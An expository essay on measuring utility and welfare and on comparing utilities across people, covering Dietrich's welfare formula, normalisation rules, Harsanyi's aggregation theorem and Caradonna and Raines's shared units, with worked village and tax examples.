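Alaoui and Penta suggest an artificial good, the share of a large anonymous population that receives a token. Someone who wants these strangers to have tokens might care as much about the last recipient as about the first. Rescues of strangers could work the same way for Carlsmith's rescuer, who counts each life equally. We could then measure the size of a gain in rescues, much as Fisher hoped to do with loaves of bread. But the rescuer could still have a positive α, and would then prefer saving ten people for certain to a 1% chance of saving a thousand. Rescues would be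 the unit of f but not of the utility used to predict choices between gambles.

They also suggest that neuroscientists might find a measure of value in the brain, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. To use it, we would first have to accept that equal differences in firing rate represent equal differences in value.

Eva, the patient whose utility is the square root of her QALYs, shows why passing the two tests isn't enough. Suppose we value states of health by the number of times her remaining life doubles. She would give up 36% of any length of life for full health, so a cure is worth the same number of doublings however long she has left. Her choices among gambles over health don't depend on how long she will live either, so she passes both tests. But each doubling of her life multiplies her utility by √2, so each step in utility is larger than the last. By this yardstick Eva likes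 pure risk, even though she is cautious about gambles over years.

We should call her fond of risk only if going from one year to two adds as much value as going from twenty to forty, which is hard to believe. The tests guarantee that health trades against doublings at a constant rate, but not that every doubling has the same value. Alaoui and Penta prove that if any real good is a suitable substitute for the ideal yardstick, every good that passes the tests is suitable. The theorem doesn't establish whether a suitable good exists, because checking that would require trades involving the ideal yardstick.

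The yardstick doesn't determine where f is zero. Alaoui and Penta call f unique, but adding a constant to it changes none of the agent's comparisons, so we can set f to 0 at any level of wealth, as we did at $50,000.

### Working out welfare from gambles

Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, which he revised in February 2026, tries to do without a second good. He too treats utility as a mixture of two things, in his case a person's welfare and their attitude to risk in welfare. (He allows that we could read "welfare" as strength of preference. We have to do so for anyone who, like the mother who makes sacrifices for her children, chooses against her own good.) The same choices could come from someone whose welfare rises steadily with wealth but who dislikes risk, or from someone whose welfare rises ever more slowly and who is neutral about risk. To decide between such explanations,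 Dietrich adds three hypotheses about the welfare function W:

- Constant intrinsic risk attitude: if every possible level of welfare in a lottery rises by the same amount, so does the sure level that is equally good. If an even chance of 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4, an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as 2.4.
- Full range: welfare can take any value, however high or low.
- Normalisation: at some reference point, such as the poverty line, welfare is 0 and an extra dollar adds 1.

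The constant attitude to risk again makes utility linear or exponential, this time in welfare. Solving for welfare gives

W = log(ρU + 1)/ρ,

where ρ plays the same part as Alaoui and Penta's α with the opposite sign. If ρ is 0, W is just U.

The full range of welfare then determines ρ. Suppose a person's utility has no lower limit but has an upper limit that it never reaches. Welfare has to rise without limit as utility approaches that upper limit, and the formula allows this only if ρU + 1 shrinks to 0 there. So ρ must be −1 divided by the upper limit. If utility has a lower limit but no upper one, ρ is −1 divided by the lower limit. If it has neither, ρ is 0.

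Tara and Victor both have a poverty line of $20,000. Tara's utility for wealth x is 20,000 × (1 − 20,000/x), which never reaches 20,000, so her ρ is −1/20,000. Victor's utility is 40,000 × (√(x/20,000) − 1), which never falls to −40,000, so his ρ is 1/40,000.

| Wealth | Tara's utility | Victor's utility | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $40,000 | 10,000 | 16,569 | 13,863 |
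| $80,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 | 27,726 |

The second doubling of wealth adds half as much as the first to Tara's utility, but more than the first to Victor's. Dietrich's measure gives both of them the same welfare, 20,000 × log(x/20,000), so each doubling adds the same amount. The same formula holds for every utility function that is a power or a logarithm of wealth, so welfare follows Bernoulli's logarithmic curve even for people who don't gamble as Bernoulli thought they should.

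The economist John Harsanyi would have denied that an attitude to risk makes utility differ from welfare. On his view, if someone turns down a gamble that has the higher average welfare by our figures, our figures are wrong. Wakker would attribute the attitude to risk to how people weight probabilities, which also leaves utility as the measure of welfare. An ordinalist would object that the hypothesis about risk mentions welfare, which nobody can observe. Dietrich replies that scientists routinely use hypotheses to infer what they can't observe from what they can. He also derives the constant attitude to risk from two other principles, that preferences stay consistent over time and that they depend only on changes in welfare.

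The assumption of a full range seems the easiest to doubt. Someone may think that a life can get only so good, however rich the person becomes. The assumption also makes welfare at ordinary levels of wealth depend on gambles that no one will ever face. Suppose Tara's utility follows the formula up to a trillion dollars and then grows logarithmically, without limit. Her choices below a trillion dollars stay the same. But her utility now has no upper or lower limit, so ρ is 0 and her welfare equals her utility. Her welfare at $80,000 is therefore 15,000 instead of 27,726.

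## Does a shared concrete unit make different people's utilities comparable?

A village has money for one new amenity, and two residents, Grace and Hugo, disagree about what to build. On utility scales derived from gambles, a park has a utility of 1 for Grace and 0.4 for Hugo, and a swimming pool has 0 for Grace and 1 for Hugo. The park has the larger total, 1.4 to the pool's 1. But the unit of each scale is arbitrary, so we can multiply all of Hugo's utilities by 10. The pool then has the larger total, 10 to the park's 5, although neither Grace nor Hugo would choose differently in any gamble. (Only the units cause trouble here. Moving the zero of Hugo's scale would add the same amount to both totals.)

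Using the same concrete unit for Grace and Hugo, such as the gain from a normal day to a day with a tasty sandwich, does not by itself make their utilities comparable. The sandwich may matter a great deal to Grace and hardly at all to Hugo, so the unit may not be the same size for both. To convert one scale into the other, we would need to know how much the sandwich matters to Grace compared with Hugo, which is the kind of comparison we wanted the unit to provide.

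The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to learn how their units of utility are related. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, use this remark as their epigraph and try to supply such a thing. Most earlier proposals set everyone's units by simpler rules.

### Three rules, three winners

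Suppose the village has five possible projects. The first two columns of numbers give Grace's and Hugo's utilities, with 0 for each person's worst project and 1 for their best. The others give the totals under three rules.

| Project | Grace | Hugo | Total if worst = 0 and best = 1 | Total with equal variance | Total if $1 = 1 util |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 3.43 | 220 |
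| Library | 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.35 | 3.53 | 265 |
| Pool | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.07 | 300 |
| Car park | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.53 | 150 |
| Bandstand | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 100 |

The last column counts an extra dollar as one util for everyone, a rule that *VNM expected utility theory* mentions. For Grace, going from the worst project to the best adds 100 times as much utility as an extra dollar, and for Hugo it adds 300 times as much, so the pool wins. The rule assumes that a dollar matters equally to both. But if Hugo is much richer than Grace, his 300 may only reflect how little a dollar matters to him, in which case the rule gives him more influence because he is rich.

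Setting everyone's worst and best outcomes to 0 and 1 favours the park. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derive this rule from weakened versions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's axioms for combining people's preferences. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, the outcomes set to 0 and 1 are generally the worst and best options, but the basic idea requires only a "bad" one and a "good" one.

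The 0–1 rule treats the gap between the worst and best outcomes as equally important for everyone, even if Grace cares a lot about the village and Hugo hardly cares. Karni and Weymark defend this as an ethical choice in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (2024). They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the postulate of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

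The rule also lets projects that nobody will build affect the result. If the council drops the bandstand, the park becomes Hugo's worst project. His utilities are then 0 for the park, 0.42 for the library and 1 for the pool, and the library beats the park by 1.12 to 1. Even with the bandstand on the list, Hugo can get the library by falsely claiming that the park is worth only 0.3 to him, which lowers the park's total to 1.3, below the library's.

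*Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that no normalisation (a rule for putting utilities on a common scale) avoids either problem if it respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. The dollar rule seems to avoid the first, but only by treating an extra dollar as an option that always counts. Dhillon and Mertens accept the dependence on other options because they hold that we can learn how strongly someone prefers one thing to another only by comparing both with something else.

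The remaining rule gives everyone's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance from a person's own mean. Grace's utilities have the larger variance because most of them lie at the ends of her scale, while most of Hugo's lie nearer the middle of his. Equalising the variances shrinks her scale relative to his, and the library wins.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equal variance, mainly for comparing moral theories. The economist Amartya Sen had objected that the 0–1 rule is no fairer than other symmetrical rules, such as setting the worst option's utility to 0 and the sum of all options' utilities to 1. The paper replies that we can judge such rules by whether they give everyone an "equal say".

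Its main case against the 0–1 rule is Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The worst possible outcome on the utilitarian theory is ten billion lives of agony. The absolutist theory puts nearly every act at the top or bottom of its scale, with any lie at the bottom. Under the 0–1 rule, a lie is therefore as bad on one theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the other, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer to save her family. Equal variance reduces the absolutist theory's influence, but it too depends on which options we include and how much weight we give each. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, whose author worked on the problem with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, reports that in a certain sense their search for a principled rule failed.

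### Sharing power or sharing welfare

How serious this failure is depends on the rule's purpose. The rule might be meant to measure how much things matter to different people, or to stop someone with extremely strong preferences from deciding everything, even if those preferences really are stronger.

*VNM expected utility theory* takes the second view, and says that normalised utilities distribute decision-making power rather than welfare. A group may have to decide how much holiday each member gets or which charity to support, and the choice of charity need not affect any member's own welfare. If each member's stated utilities must have a fixed mean and variance, nobody can win every vote "by shouting giant numbers". On this view, the library's win shows only that it is the fair choice when Grace and Hugo have equal influence.

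Such fairness works best over many decisions. The essay discusses an example from AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. One project gives everyone on Earth 1 util, while another gives slightly over twelve billion utils to one randomly chosen person and takes 1 util from everybody else. With about six billion people, the totals are nearly equal. Over trillions of such projects, everyone would probably win at some point, but in a single decision the second project gives one person nearly all the influence.

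Health services use another normalisation when they add up QALYs across patients, counting a year in full health as 1 for everyone, whether or not the patient enjoys life. We could instead apply the 0–1 rule to each patient, with immediate death as 0 and the rest of a healthy life as 1. The two rules can give different answers about whom to save. Suppose a hospital can save either one patient with 60 healthy years left or two patients with 5 each. Counting QALYs gives 60 for the first choice and 10 for the second, while the 0–1 rule gives 1 and 2. Facts about the patients' health can't tell us whether to give equal weight to each year of life or to the rest of each patient's life.

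### Harsanyi's theorem

All three rules add up utilities, and so far we have no reason to do that rather than, say, multiply them. In 1955 Harsanyi gave one. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so do the preferences we use to decide for the whole group. Suppose also that these social preferences satisfy the Pareto principle: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers it, so does society. Then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

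W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c,

in which every person's weight can be positive.

For Grace and Hugo, we can see why with four outcomes. Let Z give both of them a utility of 0 and C give both a utility of 1. Let A give 1 to Grace and 0 to Hugo, and B the reverse. A coin toss between A and B has an expected utility of ½ for each of them, and so does a toss between C and Z. Since both people are indifferent between the tosses, society must be too. If W(Z) = 0, then

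½W(A) + ½W(B) = ½W(C), so W(C) = W(A) + W(B).

The same reasoning allowed Nadia to add her utilities for deaths and cost. Here W(A) is Grace's weight and W(B) is Hugo's.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we multiply Hugo's utilities by 10 and divide his weight by 10, society's preferences stay the same. In the village, if Grace's weight is 1 on the 0–1 scale, the park wins when Hugo's weight is below 1.2, the library when it is between 1.2 and 2, and the pool when it is above 2. All these choices satisfy Harsanyi's conditions.

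The conditions are also stricter than they look when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose Grace thinks the chance of rain is 80% and Hugo thinks it is 20%. They make a bet that moves 1 util from Hugo to Grace if it rains and from Grace to Hugo if it doesn't. Each expects to gain 0.6 utils, so by the Pareto principle the bet is an improvement. But if their weights are equal, the bet doesn't change the total, whether or not it rains. Broome explains that, in general, society's preferences can satisfy both the axioms and the Pareto principle only if everyone agrees about probabilities.

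Two later proposals determine the weights. Karni and Weymark add an impartiality condition. If only two people disagree about two lotteries, and their opposing preferences are equally strong on the 0–1 scale, society must be indifferent between the lotteries. This makes the weights equal on that scale.

Börgers and Choo, in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, infer the weights from the planner's choices. Suppose the planner equally values a 10-point rise in Grace's chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst and a 5-point rise in Hugo's chance of getting his best instead of his worst. Hugo's weight on the 0–1 scale is then twice Grace's. Börgers and Choo add three axioms for such trade-offs and again arrive at equal weights. Both proposals make utilities comparable through a judgement about how to treat people, which no fact about Grace's or Hugo's preferences could supply.

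### Is it a sum of welfare?

Harsanyi thought his theorem justified utilitarianism, but Sen replied that it "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity. Classical utilitarians wanted to add up welfare, and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility need not measure it. Suppose Grace's and Hugo's utilities are the square roots of their welfare. One policy gives Grace 16 units of welfare and Hugo none, and another gives Grace 9 and Hugo 4. The first has more total welfare, 16 to 13, but the second has more total utility, 5 to 4.

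The economist John Weymark developed the objection in 1991 in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. The axioms concern only how people rank lotteries, and the square of a lottery's expected utility gives the same ranking, provided that no utility is negative. If we described people by these squares, society would no longer maximise a weighted sum of the numbers. Weymark concluded that it doesn't matter ethically whether the formula is a sum.

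Harsanyi replied that if Sen agreed a good policy maximises a weighted sum of these utilities, then refusing to call them welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, offers a better defence of Harsanyi. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity. People could say which life was better, but their usage didn't settle whether one improvement was exactly twice another. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning, rather than confusing utility with welfare, and then asked whether utilitarianism was true in that sense. Greaves accepts that he established only a weighted version of utilitarianism.

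Her defence is less convincing for utilitarians who had a definite quantity in mind. Jevons, for example, meant the areas under his curves of feeling, and it is unclear whether utilities derived from gambles would match them.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen without relying on vagueness. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already has a measure of each person's welfare and ranks riskless outcomes by the total. They then suppose this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the utilitarian must also rank riskless outcomes by a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

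The two sums can agree everywhere only if each person's utility is linear in their welfare, and the square-root utilities are not. Total welfare is 16 whether Grace gets all 16 units, Hugo gets all 16, or each gets 8. The first two outcomes have the same weighted utility only if the weights are equal, but then the even split has a total utility of 5.7, compared with 4 for each of the others.

Sen's gap between utility and welfare therefore closes for a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions, provided that people's preferences differ enough and that utility and welfare change smoothly enough. A utilitarian can still refuse to apply the conditions to society, for instance because they think a fair coin toss is better than simply favouring one person, as in Diamond's example. Fleurbaey and Mongin also point out that other social observers who accept the conditions get only a weighted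 sum.

In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark considered another reply, from Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse. He conceded that they had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think this feature rescued Harsanyi's conclusion.

### Looking for an outside thing

Caradonna and Raines approach comparability through changes to outcomes. Suppose the village builds the library and must choose h, its weekly opening hours, and c, the weekly hours of concerts. Grace's utility is h + 6√c and Hugo's is h + √c. An extra opening hour adds 1 to each utility, whatever h and c are. It is the same change to the same library, so both can use it as a measure.

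Suppose the village could increase concerts from 4 hours to 9 by cutting 3 opening hours. The extra concerts add 6 to Grace's utility and 1 to Hugo's, and the shorter opening hours take 3 from each. Grace gains 3 and Hugo loses 2, so the total rises by 1.

This works because one good enters both utilities linearly. Most preferences don't have that form, so Caradonna and Raines replace the opening hour with what they call a virtual commodity. This is a family of changes φₜ, one for each amount t, that turn an outcome x into another outcome φₜ(x). Making no change leaves x as it was, and adding t units and then s units is the same as adding t + s at once:

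φ₀(x) = x and φₛ(φₜ(x)) = φₜ₊ₛ(x).

One such family is "add t opening hours". Another is "multiply every quantity by eᵗ", where adding about 0.69 units doubles every quantity. Some changes may be impossible, such as removing more hours than there are.

A virtual commodity is a unit for the utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every outcome x and every possible amount t. Adding t units of it must always add t to utility. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, for example, multiplying wealth by eᵗ meets this condition.

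A virtual commodity can serve as a unit for someone's preferences if it passes two tests. The person must always prefer more of it to less, and adding the same amount to two outcomes must never change which of them the person prefers. Caradonna and Raines prove that every virtual commodity that passes is a unit for some utility function representing those preferences, and that every such function has at least one unit of this kind. (They consider only smooth utility functions.)

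The unit also fixes the utility function, except for an additive constant. To see why, suppose u and f(u) represent the same preferences and share a unit. Adding t units raises both by t, so

f(u(x) + t) = f(u(x)) + t.

Every increase in u must then produce an equal increase in f(u), so f can only add a constant, which leaves the choice of zero free. The converse doesn't hold, because one utility function can have many units. If utility is the sum of two quantities, adding t to either quantity or t/2 to each raises utility by t.

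This theory doesn't use gambles, so when the outcomes are certain, as at the library, the functions may not predict choices among lotteries.

### When people share a unit

Caradonna and Raines call several people's utility functions comparable if they share a unit. They claim that a planner who compares one person's gain with another's loss can then consistently treat both as amounts of the same thing. They don't claim that comparable utilities measure what anyone feels.

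Some societies have no shared unit. If three selfish people divide a fixed cake, one can get more only if another gets less, so no change is good for all of them. Even where shared units exist, they don't fit every set of utility functions. If two people have identical preferences and we describe one person's by u and the other's by u³, the functions can't share a unit, because they don't differ by a constant.

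We can use gradients to test whether a set of utility functions is comparable. A person's gradient lists how fast their utility rises with each quantity. Under a mild regularity condition, the functions are comparable exactly when, at every outcome, no weighted sum of the gradients is zero, where the weights add up to 1 and may be negative. A zero sum would rule out a shared unit. Adding the unit would raise everyone's utility at a rate of 1, so it would also raise the weighted sum of their utilities at a rate of 1. But if the weighted sum of the gradients is zero, the weighted sum of the utilities has a rate of change of zero, whatever is added.

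At the library, Grace's gradient is (1, 3/√c) and Hugo's is (1, 1/(2√c)). Any combination of the two with weights adding up to 1 has 1 as its first entry, so it can't be zero, and the utilities pass the test.

They would also pass if we doubled Hugo's utility. The new unit is then 0.4 of an opening hour plus enough concerts to raise √c by 0.1. This adds 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 to Grace's utility and 2 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 1 to Hugo's doubled utility. With this unit, the plan for more concerts raises Grace's utility by 3 and lowers Hugo's by 4, so the total falls by 1 and the village should reject it. Both units are concrete and shared, but they lead to opposite decisions.

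The more people with different preferences we include, the less we can do this. Suppose Ines also uses the library, and her utility is h + 3√c. The three original functions share the opening hour as a unit. If we double only Hugo's, the three no longer share a unit. We can still adopt the mixed unit, but it adds only 0.7 to Ines's utility, so we would have to divide hers by 0.7. Caradonna and Raines prove that in a sufficiently varied society, only a few numbers can still be adjusted in this way.

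They argue that once we have chosen a unit, we should simply add people's utilities. They consider a planner who uses only the comparisons that the unit supports, respects the Pareto principle, treats everyone alike, and ranks any two outcomes using only people's utilities for those two. Such a planner must rank outcomes by the unweighted sum of comparable utilities. However, choosing a unit amounts to choosing the weights that Harsanyi left open.

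For people who satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, two well-known rules correspond to different units. Suppose the village fund will pay every resident the same amount, either $0, $50 or $100. Grace finds a certain $50 as good as a 90% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, while Hugo finds it as good as a 20% chance. The village can give everyone $50 for certain or toss a coin to decide whether everyone gets $100 or nothing.

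| Shared unit | What we add up | Certain $50 | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move probability from $0 to $100 | utilities on the 0–1 scale | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Multiply the chances of all prizes above $0 by eᵗ | logarithms of those utilities | log 0.9 + log 0.2 = −1.71 | log 0.5 + log 0.5 = −1.39 |

The first unit gives the 0–1 rule, which favours the certain $50. The second gives a rule named after the mathematician John Nash, which ranks options by multiplying together how far each person's utility is above that of the worst outcome. This rule favours the coin toss. Moving probability between other prizes gives weighted sums like Harsanyi's.

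Caradonna and Raines prove that in a sufficiently varied society, the only shared units are changes of these two kinds and mixtures of them. This result partly answers Weymark's charge that using von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities is arbitrary, because most other ways of numbering the same preferences don't have a shared unit. But it gives no reason to prefer those utilities to their logarithms. Caradonna and Raines say we need further economic or ethical considerations to choose among the possible units.

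### Adding up people's dollars

Money-metric utility is the least money that would buy a person an equally good bundle at fixed reference prices. Economists comparing policies may be tempted to add these dollar figures across people, because they appear to give everyone a common unit. Caradonna and Raines quote the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1974 called this practice a "perversion" and wrote that "any such temptation should be resisted".

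Their example has three households that buy two goods, here fuel and food. I have put their figures into dollars.

| Household | Income | Spending on fuel | Spending on food | Money-metric gain from an extra $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,000 | $200 | $800 | $1.11 |
| Second | $1,000 | $500 | $500 | $1.33 |
| Third | $2,000 | $1,600 | $400 | $1.67 |

Fuel and food now cost the same, but at the reference prices fuel costs twice as much as food. A household that relies heavily on fuel therefore needs more money at those prices to match its present standard of living, which is why the figures in the last column differ.

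The government wants to raise $10 with a small tax on either fuel or food. The money-metric losses add up to $15.46 for the fuel tax and $13.07 for the food tax, so the food tax is better by this measure.

These money-metric utilities fail the gradient test. When a household has one unit of each good, the three gradients are (2/3, 4/3), (4/3, 4/3) and (2, 1). Multiplying them by 6, −9 and 4, weights that add up to 1, gives vectors that sum to zero. So no single change to a bundle of goods always adds the same amount to all three utilities, even though we state them all in dollars at the same prices.

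The logarithms of the same utilities do share a unit, because multiplying everything a household consumes by eᵗ raises the logarithm by the same amount for every household. A small loss is then measured as a share of the household's income. These shares add up to 0.65% for the fuel tax and 0.88% for the food tax, so taxing fuel is better by this measure.

Caradonna and Raines conclude that adding money-metric utilities requires an ethical judgement from outside their theory. Their alternative also requires such a judgement. It treats a $20 loss to the third household as equal to a $10 loss to the first, which is poorer. Someone who thinks the poorer household's loss matters more can reject the unit without being wrong about either household's preferences.
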